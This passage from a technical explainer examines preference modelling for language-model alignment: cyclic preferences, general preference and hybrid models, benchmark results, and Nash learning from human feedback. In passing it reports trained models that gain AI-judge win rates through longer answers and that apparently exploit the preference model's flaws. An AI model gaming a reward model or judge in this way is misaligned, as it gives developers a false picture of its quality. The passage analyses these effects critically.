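In the smallest version, each answer gets two numbers, which we can picture as an arrow on a flat surface. If A's numbers are a₁ and a₂, and B's are b₁ and b₂, the score of A over B is

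s(A, B) = a₁b₂ − a₂b₁,

and the probability that A beats B is σ(s(A, B)), where σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model. Swapping A and B changes only the sign of the score. If A has a 70% chance of beating B, B therefore has exactly a 30% chance of beating A, and the order of presentation can't matter. This property is called skew-symmetry. In matrix form, the formula turns A's arrow by 90 degrees with the fixed matrix that has rows (0, −1) and (1, 0), and then takes the inner product with B's arrow.

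Three arrows of length 1, spaced 120 degrees apart, produce a cycle. Let A be (1, 0), B be (−0.5, 0.866) and C be (−0.5, −0.866). Then

- s(A, B) = 1 × 0.866 − 0 × (−0.5) = 0.866
- s(B, C) = (−0.5) × (−0.866) − 0.866 × (−0.5) = 0.866
- s(C, A) = (−0.5) × 0 − (−0.866) × 1 = 0.866

Each answer beats the next with probability σ(0.866), or 70%, just above the two-thirds limit for cycles that arise when individually consistent people disagree. The formula can represent a cycle whatever its cause, so we can't infer the cause from a good fit.

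Bradley–Terry is the special case in which every answer's second number is 1 and its first is an ordinary reward r. The formula then gives r(A) × 1 − 1 × r(B), the difference between the rewards. In practice, Zhang and colleagues fix the length of every arrow at 1, which rules out this exact case, but arrows that point in nearly the same direction come close to it. Arrows that all fit within less than half a circle always give a consistent ranking, so a cycle requires arrows that surround the centre.

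Larger versions give each answer four, six or eight numbers. The model applies the formula to each successive pair of numbers and adds the results, weighted according to the prompt. Zhang and colleagues suggest that different pairs of numbers may come to represent qualities such as helpfulness or style, but nothing in the training ties a pair to a named quality. The model also multiplies scores by ten before converting them to probabilities, so its predictions can be much more confident than 70%.

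With enough numbers per answer, the formula can match any set of pairwise probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. One of the proofs gives each of n answers 2n numbers, which act as a lookup table storing half of the answer's log-odds against every other answer. The proof shows that suitable vectors exist, but not that a model with eight numbers per answer will find them or predict new comparisons well.

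The general preference model needs about as much compute as a reward model. For 100 answers, a language model processes each answer once, and comparing all 4,950 pairs then takes only a few multiplications per pair.

### Training a language model on pair scores

Reinforcement learning needs to know how strongly to encourage each answer, so a table of pairwise scores has to become one number per answer. Zhang and colleagues' method, general preference optimization, samples several answers to a prompt and averages each one's score against the whole sample. It then moves the language model towards

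new probability ∝ old probability × exp(average score / β),

where β controls the size of the step, and repeats the process with answers from the updated model.

If the scores came from a Bradley–Terry model, an answer's average would be its reward minus the sample's mean reward, so the same answers would always score highest. With a cycle like the one above, an answer's average depends on which other answers are in the sample. Suppose a sample of eight contains six copies of A, one of B and one of C. C beats every copy of A and loses only to B, so its average is 0.54. B's average is −0.54 and A's is zero. Training makes C more common, which helps B, because B beats C. If all three are equally common, every average is zero and training leaves their proportions unchanged.

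Zhang and colleagues prove that the average of the successive language models approaches an equilibrium closely related to the Nash policy. Their version maximises average log-odds instead of the share of comparisons won, which gives lopsided wins more weight. A 99% win rate against a rival scores 4.6, a 73% win rate scores 1, and a 27% win rate scores −1. An answer that beats one rival 99% of the time and four others 27% of the time has a positive average score, even though it wins only 41% of its comparisons.

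### Cycles made by switching criteria

To test whether their model could learn cycles, Zhang and colleagues built cycles from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which an AI model rated answers for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. They looked for sets of three answers that form a cycle when the pairs are not all judged on the same criterion. In their example, A beats B on honesty, B beats C on helpfulness, and C beats A on honesty. Honesty alone would rank the answers C, A, B, so the cycle exists only because B and C are compared on helpfulness.

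They made four datasets of 216 to 363 examples and trained a 2-billion-parameter model on each for 50 passes. The general preference model got 100% of comparisons right on all four. Bradley–Terry reward models got 62.4%, 61.6%, 50.0% and 62.9%.

Zhang and colleagues compare the reward model's accuracy to random guessing, but a strict ranking of three answers in a cycle gets one or two of the three comparisons right. If the test covers all three pairs equally, no reward model can score above 67%, and three of the four results are close to that limit. The test also reused answers from the training data in different pairs, so it doesn't show whether the general preference model can predict cycles among new answers.

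The researchers created these cyclic preferences by choosing which criterion decided each pair. A person who switched criteria in the same way would have cyclic preferences, much like the people in Tversky's experiments, but the datasets can't show that anyone does this. They are good evidence that the general preference model can represent cycles, but they don't measure how often people's judgments are cyclic.

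The paper also gives two examples meant to show cycles without a change of criteria. In one, three answers about an arts centre in Mississippi have total ratings of 14, 13 and 17 across the four criteria, which puts them in a clear order. The supposed cycle depends on what "some evaluators" and "others" might prefer, so at most it illustrates disagreement between people.

### Separating a ranking from a cycle

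Real judgments probably contain both a ranking and some departures from it. Any full set of log-odds splits in exactly one way into a ranking part and a cyclic part, as Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026) explain in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*. The ranking part for a pair is the difference between the two options' scores, where each option's score is its average log-odds against all the options, counting itself as zero. The cyclic part is the remainder. With three options, the cyclic part for each pair around the loop is a third of the sum of the loop's log-odds.

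| A beats B / B beats C / C beats A | Log-odds | Scores of A, B, C | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73% / 73% / 73% | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 73% / 73% / 27% | 1, 1, −1 | 0.67, 0, −0.67 | 0.33 |
| 73% / 73% / 12% | 1, 1, −2 | 1, 0, −1 | 0 |

The middle row has a cyclic part even though its preferences form a consistent order of A, then B, then C. The preferences form a cycle only when the cyclic part outweighs the gaps between the scores.

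Okahara and colleagues point out that models based on vectors mix the two parts together, which makes it hard to tell how much of a prediction is cyclic. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, therefore build the split into the model. Their Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model computes

s(A, B) = r(A) − r(B) + c(A, B),

where r is an ordinary reward and c is the score from a general preference model.

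Their main reason is that one answer may be clearly better than every answer in a cycle. The two-number version of the general preference model can't represent this, because the arrows in a cycle surround the centre, and an answer can beat them all only if they lie on the same side of its own arrow. Four numbers per answer make it possible. Huang and colleagues argue that any fixed number of dimensions still fails for some cycles, but their proof assumes that each answer in the cycle has the same arrow in every pair of numbers. The first pair alone could store the cycle's preferences, leaving the second free for the best answer. Their argument is therefore convincing only for the two-number version.

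They tested this on more data built from UltraFeedback, in which three answers form a cycle and a fourth beats them all. The two-number model never learned the cycle. The hybrid identified the best answer sooner than a four-number general preference model and ended with higher accuracy. A plain reward model could get at most five of the six pairs right, or 83%, so even here most of the comparisons fit a ranking.

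The trained hybrid doesn't fully separate the two parts. For c to contain no ranking information, the answers' vectors must average to zero. In the 2-billion-parameter model, their average was about (0.13, −0.51), a vector more than half the maximum possible length. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the part they call cyclic may also help rank answers.

### Results on benchmarks without cycles

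RewardBench tests whether a model can pick the better of two answers. RewardBench 2 is harder and mostly tests whether a model can pick the best of four. The table gives the best score for each method, in percent. Zhang and colleagues ran the original comparison, and Huang and colleagues retrained all the models from scratch.

| Benchmark and model size | Bradley–Terry | General preference model | Hybrid |
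|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, 2B, original | 74.85 | 82.29 | not tested |
| RewardBench, 2B, repeated | 79.76 | 80.99 | 82.20 |
| RewardBench, 8B, original | 90.56 | 91.90 | not tested |
| RewardBench, 8B, repeated | 90.46 | 91.14 | 91.99 |
| RewardBench 2, 2B | 55.93 | 56.40 | 57.63 |
| RewardBench 2, 8B | 70.10 | 70.08 | 70.95 |

The most impressive result, a 7.44-point gain for the 2B model, shrank to 1.23 points when Huang and colleagues repeated the comparison. This was mainly because the Bradley–Terry model scored about five points higher the second time. The two- and four-number general preference models scored within a point of their original results. The first Bradley–Terry model was probably trained badly, which would explain most of the original gain.

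The remaining gains are about as large as the effect of minor design choices. Zhang and colleagues tried 16 versions of their 8B model, varying the number of dimensions, the weights and whether all vectors had the same length. The scores ranged from 90.18 to 91.90, and three versions did worse than Bradley–Terry. The hybrid's advantage is more consistent. Huang and colleagues tested 16 versions on RewardBench 2, and 15 beat the Bradley–Terry model of the same size. But they got their best 8B result after they removed a constraint that was meant to help, and their main 8B hybrid scored 60.11% in mathematics, compared with 64.48% for Bradley–Terry.

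Huang and colleagues particularly emphasize the benchmark's "Ties" questions, which have several equally valid answers. The 8B hybrid scored 74.51% on these, and the other two methods each scored 73.53%. All the scores in this category are multiples of 1/102, so the difference seems to be a single question.

The ability to represent cycles can't explain these gains, because the benchmark questions contain no cycles. Each question has either one better and one worse answer or a single best answer among four, so a reward model with good enough scores could get them all right. The general preference model may do better because its extra outputs let it learn more from the same data or make training more stable. To find out, researchers could compare it with a reward model that has a larger final layer but still gives each answer one score.

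Developers can also improve a reward model's training data instead of changing the model's form. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) keeps the Bradley–Terry model and looks for cycles in the labels. If a cycle contradicts a trusted reward model based on human judgments, the method corrects the labels or gives them less weight. The paper reports 93% human agreement on objective questions and 84% on subjective ones, compared with 81% and 76% for labels from people alone. This method could remove a cycle that reflects someone's real preferences, as could deleting cycles from an AI judge's verdicts. *Skywork-Reward-V2* leaves models that can represent cycles to future work.

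### Higher win rates from longer answers

Zhang and colleagues also used their model to train an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 and tested the result on AlpacaEval, whose AI judge tends to favour long answers. The benchmark therefore also reports a length-controlled win rate, which corrects for this. These are the results after three rounds of general preference optimization:

| Source of the scores | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average length in tokens |
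|---|---|---|---|
| 2B Bradley–Terry | 44.20% | 42.21% | 2,151 |
| 2B general preference model | 48.25% | 37.74% | 2,582 |
| 8B Bradley–Terry | 38.56% | 40.37% | 1,969 |
| 8B general preference model | 41.54% | 38.98% | 3,249 |

They made 12 such comparisons with this judge, across two model sizes, two training methods and three rounds. The general preference model led to longer answers and a higher raw win rate in all 12, but to a lower length-controlled win rate in ten. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it may be better at recognising the value of comprehensive answers, which would be an advantage for some users. However, the 8B model's results on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, are evidence against this explanation. By the third round, the 8B model trained with the general preference model scored 7.54 out of 10, compared with 8.26 for the one trained on Bradley–Terry scores.

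When the training was changed to correct for length, the general preference model's length-controlled win rate was 45.55% and Bradley–Terry's was 45.51%. Most of the apparent improvement on this benchmark therefore seems to come from length.

The hybrid model did better on the length-controlled measure. With 2B scoring models, the trained language model won 40.08% of comparisons using Bradley–Terry, 40.25% using the general preference model and 43.00% using the hybrid. Huang and colleagues raised the hybrid's figure to 44.75% by relying mostly on its ranking part and phasing in its cyclic part during training. In the first round, the ranking part had double its normal weight and the cyclic part had none. By the third and last round, the cyclic part had 42% of its normal weight. Starting with the cyclic part instead gave worse results with the 8B scoring model, 38.66% compared with 41.90%.

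### Several scores or real cycles?

The largest gain so far comes from Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*. They sample eight answers to each prompt and use a general preference model with three pairs of numbers per answer. For each pair of numbers, they average an answer's scores against the other seven. They then rescale the averages so that all three sets have the same spread, and add the three results. The rescaling keeps one quality, such as length, from dominating just because its scores vary more. A separate monitor adjusts the weights if most of the variation starts to come from one set.

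The resulting language model had a length-controlled win rate of 56.51% on AlpacaEval, compared with 41.92% for one trained with a Bradley–Terry reward model. Its answers were shorter, at 1,600 tokens against 1,893, so length can't explain the gain. Preference cycles are also a poor explanation.

| Pairs of numbers per answer | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 44.21% |
| 2 | 51.86% |
| 3 | 56.51% |
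| 6 | 55.74% |

One pair of numbers is enough to represent a cycle, as the three arrows showed, though Umer and colleagues treat the one-pair version as equivalent to a scalar reward. Most of the improvement came from adding more pairs to a model that could already represent cycles.

The averaging also removes much of the information about cycles. Within a group of eight answers, each answer gets three ordinary scores, one for each pair of numbers. If three equally common answers form a cycle of equally strong preferences, their averages are all zero, so training favours none of them. A cycle affects training only when some of its answers are more common than others.

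A better explanation is that keeping several scores separate makes it harder for the language model to exploit any one of them. When Umer and colleagues rescaled all the scores together, the win rate fell to 52.34% and the average length rose to 2,104 tokens. Without the monitor, the win rate was 3.67 points lower. The Bradley–Terry version had neither separate rescaling nor a monitor. A fairer comparison would give both to three ordinary reward models. If those models performed as well, developers could get the same benefit without assuming that anyone's preferences are cyclic.

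The Chatbot Arena votes support the same conclusion, since a general preference model predicted them no better than plain scores did. However, cycles among individual answers could still matter.

### A probability for every pair

The general preference model drops transitivity but keeps completeness. It gives every pair of answers a probability, and its closest representation of two incomparable answers is 50%. It would predict the same for a tie or an even split between annotators.

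It can, however, reproduce the choices of someone who passes the small-improvement test. In the earlier example, the person picks the improved answer A+ over A 90% of the time but picks each of them over B only half the time, a pattern that no Bradley–Terry scores can fit. A general preference model with four numbers per answer can fit it by describing A and A+ with the first two numbers and B with the last two.

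A developer who fits a hybrid model to these choices could mistake incomparability for cyclic preference. The log-odds around the loop from A+ to A to B and back are 2.2, 0 and 0, so the split described by Okahara and colleagues gives every pair a cyclic part of 0.73. But the person's preferences contain no cycle, because two of the three comparisons have no winner. To tell the two apart, developers would need "cannot compare" labels in the data and a model with a separate output for them.

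## Nash learning from human feedback

When a preference model predicts cycles, there may be no best answer for a developer to train towards. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, then whichever answer the language model gives, they would prefer another. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Rémi Munos and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose training towards a way of answering that no other way beats more than half the time. Such a way of answering exists even when preferences form a cycle.

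### A game between two policies

A policy is the set of probabilities with which a language model gives each possible answer to a prompt. Developers first train a preference model on human comparisons. They then look for the policy π that solves

max over π, min over π′, of P(π beats π′),

where P(π beats π′) is the chance, according to the preference model, that an answer drawn from π beats one drawn from π′. In other words, they judge every policy by its win rate against its toughest opponent and pick the policy with the highest such rate. This is the Nash policy. Two players who both use it are in a Nash equilibrium, which means that neither can win more often by changing policy alone.

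No policy can guarantee a win rate above 50%, because an opponent could copy it. Some policy does guarantee 50%, by the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928 for games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. If the players can randomise, the highest win rate the first player can guarantee, v, is also the lowest to which the second player can limit the first. The second player can therefore guarantee a win rate of 1 − v. Both players have the same options, so v = 1 − v, and v is 50%.

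Randomising matters when preferences form a cycle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each 73% of the time. A policy that always gives A wins only 27% of the time against C. A policy that gives each answer a third of the time wins 50% of the time against C, which is the average of 27% when it gives A, 73% when it gives B and 50% when it gives C. It also wins 50% of the time against A and against B. If the winning margins differ, the Nash policy gives each answer a probability proportional to the margin between the other two.

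### When the solution mixes answers

Liu and colleagues prove that, if no pair is exactly tied, the Nash policy mixes answers if and only if no answer beats all the others by majority. An answer that beats all the others wins more than half the time against any policy that ever gives something else, so only the policy that always gives this answer can guarantee a win rate of at least 50%. Conversely, if always giving one answer guarantees at least 50%, that answer loses to no other, and without ties it beats them all. A Nash policy that mixes answers uses at least three, because the better of two answers would beat any mixture of them.

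The Nash policy may give only one answer even when preferences contain a cycle. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, three answers form a cycle, but a fourth beats each of them with 51% to 53% of the vote, so the policy always gives the fourth. The policy can also leave out an answer that is part of a cycle. In another example, A beats B, B beats C, C beats D, and D beats A, while B also beats D and C also beats A, all with two-thirds of the vote. The Nash policy gives A, B and C a third of the time each and never gives D.

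Liu and colleagues argue that Nash learning preserves minority preferences better than RLHF does, but this is true only when there is no majority winner. If A and B are the only answers and 51% of people prefer A, the Nash policy always gives A, and so does a policy that simply maximises reward.

Voting theorists call this solution a maximal lottery, meaning a lottery over candidates that ties or beats every other lottery in average majority margin. The idea goes back to Germain Kreweras in 1965 and Peter Fishburn in 1984, and *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* applies it to language models. In the earlier example with five annotators, a reward model scored A above C only because B was among the options, whereas the maximal lottery picks C with or without B.

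*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) points out that if two populations have the same maximal lottery, merging them doesn't change it, which is useful for developers who pool datasets. Rules that always pick a single winner can't satisfy all the consistency conditions that maximal lotteries do.

### Three types of people

Munos and colleagues illustrate the difference from RLHF with a population of three types:

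- Type 1 prefers A to B.
- Type 2 prefers B to C.
- Type 3 prefers C to A.

Each type splits evenly on the other two pairs. Type 1 makes up 1/3 − ε of the population and the other two types each make up 1/3 + ε/2, where ε is a small positive or negative number.

All of type 1 and half of everyone else choose A over B, so A beats B with probability 2/3 − ε/2. By the same reasoning, B beats C and C beats A with probability 2/3 + ε/4 each. The margins above 50% are 1/6 − ε/2, 1/6 + ε/4 and 1/6 + ε/4, which sum to 1/2. The Nash policy gives each answer a probability equal to the margin between the other two divided by that sum, so A and B each get 1/3 + ε/2 and C gets 1/3 − ε.

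A reward model instead ranks the answers by their average win rate, which is 1/2 − 3ε/8 for A, 1/2 + 3ε/8 for B and 1/2 for C.

| ε | A beats B / B beats C / C beats A | Nash policy: A / B / C | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 72% / 64% / 64% | 28% / 28% / 43% | A |
| 0 | 67% / 67% / 67% | 33% / 33% / 33% | three-way tie |
| 0.1 | 62% / 69% / 69% | 38% / 38% / 23% | B |

As ε passes through zero, the reward-maximising policy jumps from always giving A to always giving B, while the Nash policy barely changes. Munos and colleagues conclude that the Nash policy is less sensitive to who is in the population and better reflects its diversity.

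The jump happens only if developers leave out RLHF's usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. When ε is 0.1, the fitted scores are about 0.1 for B, 0 for C and −0.1 for A. With a penalty weight β of 0.1 and a starting model that gives all three answers equally often, the trained model gives B 67% of the time, C 24% and A 9%. At ε = 0 it gives each answer a third of the time, and these percentages change smoothly as ε rises from 0 to 0.1.

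A small change in preferences can also cause a large change in the Nash policy. Suppose 51% of people prefer answer A to answer B, 60% prefer A to C, and 60% prefer C to B. The Nash policy then always gives A. If 2% of people switch from A to B, so that 51% now prefer B to A, the majority preferences form a cycle, and the policy gives A and B about 48% of the time each and C about 5%.

The example also allows more than one explanation of the cycle. If half of type 1 rank the answers A, B, C and half rank them C, A, B, and the other types split in the same way, then at ε = 0 the population consists of Condorcet's three annotators in equal numbers. Each person's preferences are consistent, and the cycle comes from disagreement between people. But each person of type 1 might instead prefer A to B and be unable to decide between C and either of them. This pattern, the same as in the small-improvement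 test, suggests that C is incomparable with both. The Nash policy is the same under both explanations.

### The Nash-MD algorithm

The simplest way to look for a Nash policy is to train a language model to beat its own current version. If people prefer C to A, B to C, and A to B, a model that mostly gives A can learn to give C, then B, then A again. The average of the model's policies over training may approach the Nash policy while the latest version keeps changing, but running many old versions of a language model together takes a lot of compute.

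Nash-MD, named after an optimisation method called mirror descent, addresses this with a reference model, usually the language model as it was before preference training. Each round has three steps:

1. Blend the current model with the reference model, by raising each answer's probability under the current model to the power 1 − ητ, multiplying by its probability under the reference model to the power ητ, and rescaling. Here η is the step size and τ the strength of the penalty.
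2. Work out how often each answer would beat an answer drawn from the blend.
3. Multiply each answer's probability in the blend by exp(η × its win rate), and rescale. The result is the new model.

The reference model keeps the opponent from changing too quickly, which dampens the circling. Like the penalty in RLHF, it also keeps the language model near answers for which the preference model is accurate. Munos and colleagues prove that the latest model itself approaches the solution of a game in which both players are penalised for moving away from the reference model. This game has exactly one solution, which generally differs from the original Nash policy because the penalty discourages answers that the reference model rarely gives.

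The proof assumes that the algorithm can adjust the probability of every possible answer separately, which is impossible for a language model, so the guarantee doesn't cover the practical version. That version draws one answer from the current model and one from an approximate blend, compares them using the preference model, and adjusts the current model slightly.

When the policy is restricted, the one with the highest average score can lose to another more than half the time, even if Bradley–Terry holds exactly. Suppose responses A, B and C have scores of 2.20, 0.69 and 0, and the model must give C exactly twice as often as A. If it always gives B, its average score is 0.69. If it gives A a third of the time and C two-thirds, its average is 0.73, the highest possible. But B beats this mixture 50.5% of the time. Nash learning therefore changes the training objective even when nobody's preferences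 are cyclic.

### Summaries judged by an AI model

Munos and colleagues tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts. They trained a preference model and a reward model, each with 3 billion parameters, on 92,820 human comparisons. At their best, the preference model matched people's choices on about 78% of test comparisons and the reward model on about 76%. They then trained smaller language models for 10,000 steps with each method. PaLM 2 Large, a much bigger Google model, judged 2,000 pairs of summaries for each pair of language models, so the win rates below have a sampling error of at most 2.3 points.

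| Weight of the reference model in the opponent | Wins against the starting model | Wins against RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (self-play) | 98.3% | 48.9% |
| 0.125 | 98.2% | 59.8% |
| 0.25 | 98.9% | 51.9% |
| 0.375 | 98.7% | 56.1% |
| 0.5 | 98.5% | 50.1% |
| 0.625 | 98.2% | 43.6% |
| 0.75 | 96.5% | 28.4% |
| 1 (fixed opponent) | 94.3% | 14.8% |

Mixing in a small share of the reference model worked best. The model trained only to beat the starting model did worst even at that task, winning 94.3% of the time, compared with 99.0% for the RLHF model. Munos and colleagues suspect that it had learned to exploit the preference model's flaws.

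The 59.8% win rate is weak evidence that Nash learning is better than RLHF, and Munos and colleagues say they did not set out to show that. This figure is the best result from several blends, compared with a single RLHF model. The win rate falls to 51.9% and rises again to 56.1% as the blend changes, so luck in training may account for several points. The slightly more accurate preference model may also have helped.

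There is no sign that cycles explain the gain. PaLM's judgments ranked the 14 language models in a single order, except for four models whose win rates against each other were all between 48.8% and 51.2%, within sampling error of 50%. One model beat all the others. Cycles among individual summaries could still have affected training, but the experiment didn't measure them.

### Self-play and its successors

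Swamy and colleagues call the same solution the "minimax winner" and show that training a single model is enough to find it, because two players that start out identical and learn by the same rule stay identical. Their method, self-play preference optimization, samples several attempts from one model, compares them in pairs, and uses each attempt's win rate as its reward. They prove that the average of the models over training approaches the minimax winner, and does so faster when one option clearly beats the rest.

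The experiments tested the method on small choice problems and simulated robots, not on language models. When three groups' pooled preferences formed a cycle over three options, self-play found almost exactly the right mixture of the options, while training with a reward model typically chose just one.

In another test, a simulated four-legged robot's final position lost to any position in the 45-degree slice ahead of it. The robot should have spread its final positions evenly around a circle, but its position moved around the circle as training went on, so the even spread appeared only when averaged over training. A company that released a single version of such a model would get one point on the circle rather than the even spread.

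Self-play was also less robust to noise. When Swamy and colleagues randomly reversed some of the preference labels, it matched the reward model on some tasks and did noticeably worse on others. A reward model averages over many labels, while self-play in these tests used each label directly. They suggest that training a preference model first might close the gap.

*REBEL* (2024) describes how to adapt self-play to language models. For each prompt, the language model writes at least two answers, a preference model compares them, and each answer's win rate becomes its reward. Zhang and colleagues' general preference optimization and the 2026 method by Umer and colleagues make similar comparisons within a group of answers, but use scores instead of win rates. As the previous section showed, cyclic preferences poorly explain their benchmark gains.

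### Errors in the preference model

Training can only find the Nash policy of the preference model, which may differ from that of the people it represents. In *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) show that if one answer beats all the others, the Nash policy still selects it as long as the preference model gives that answer more than a 50% chance of winning each comparison, even if the model estimates 55% where the true figure is 90%.

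Getting every majority right is hard when votes are close. Suppose an answer beats each of ten rivals with 55% of the vote, and developers estimate each win rate from 25 independent labels. They will get the majority right for any one rival 69% of the time, but for all ten only 2.6% of the time. A preference model can do better by learning from similar comparisons, but will still get some close pairs wrong.

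If no answer beats all the others, we at least want the Nash policy to stay within the Smith set, the smallest group of answers that all beat every answer outside it. Shi and colleagues prove that this also requires the predicted chances that A beats B and that B beats A to sum to 100%. Several preference models in use, including the one in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, don't guarantee this, because their predictions can depend on which answer comes first. The general preference model meets the condition by design, and developers can fix other models by averaging their predictions over both orders.

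Even a perfect preference model wouldn't make the mixture match the population's preferences. If 51% of people prefer A to B, a developer might want the language model to give A 51% of the time. Shi and colleagues prove that no smooth transformation of the pairwise preferences can guarantee this match. They find a game that guarantees it if the payoffs can depend on the number of possible answers, but for a language model that number is enormous and unknown.

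### Noise, disagreement, cycles and incomparability

Nash learning treats any noise the preference model has learned as real preference. This is often harmless with enough labels, but with few labels, random errors can turn a person's true ranking of A over B over C into a cycle. If developers treated that cycle as real, the Nash policy would give C, the person's least favourite answer, a third of the time. Bradley–Terry would do no better, because it would give all three answers the same score.

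When people disagree, randomising gives them equal chances. Each of Condorcet's three annotators would get their first, second and third choices a third of the time each. If the model always gave A, one annotator would always get their favourite and another their least favourite. But someone who asks a question only once may get the answer they like least. A model that knew which annotator was asking could give each of them their favourite. With randomising, two people who ask the same question may also get different answers, which is fine for a poem but hard to defend for advice about who qualifies for a benefit.

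The Nash policy also doesn't account for how strongly people care. In the earlier example of the college-advice chatbot, the policy would never mention the Pell Grant, no matter how badly low-income students need the information.

If one person's preferences form a cycle, the Nash policy ensures that the person would not prefer any alternative to its answers more than half the time. Users normally see one answer and have nothing to compare it with, so this guarantee is of limited use. If the person would correct the cycle on reflection, as most of the students Tversky interviewed probably would, the policy is randomising because of the person's mistake.

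Incomparability is the hardest case to represent, because Nash learning needs a probability for every pair. In the earlier small-improvement example, an annotator usually prefers the improved answer A+ to A, but picks B half the time against either. Any mixture of A+ and B is then a Nash policy, and no Nash policy ever gives A. This is sensible, since A is clearly worse than A+, but the result is fragile. If the preference model estimates that B beats each version 51% of the time, the only Nash policy is to always give B. Even when the estimate is exactly 50%, the developer can't tell from it whether A+ and B are equally good, in which case either will do, or incomparable, in which case it might be better to show the user both.
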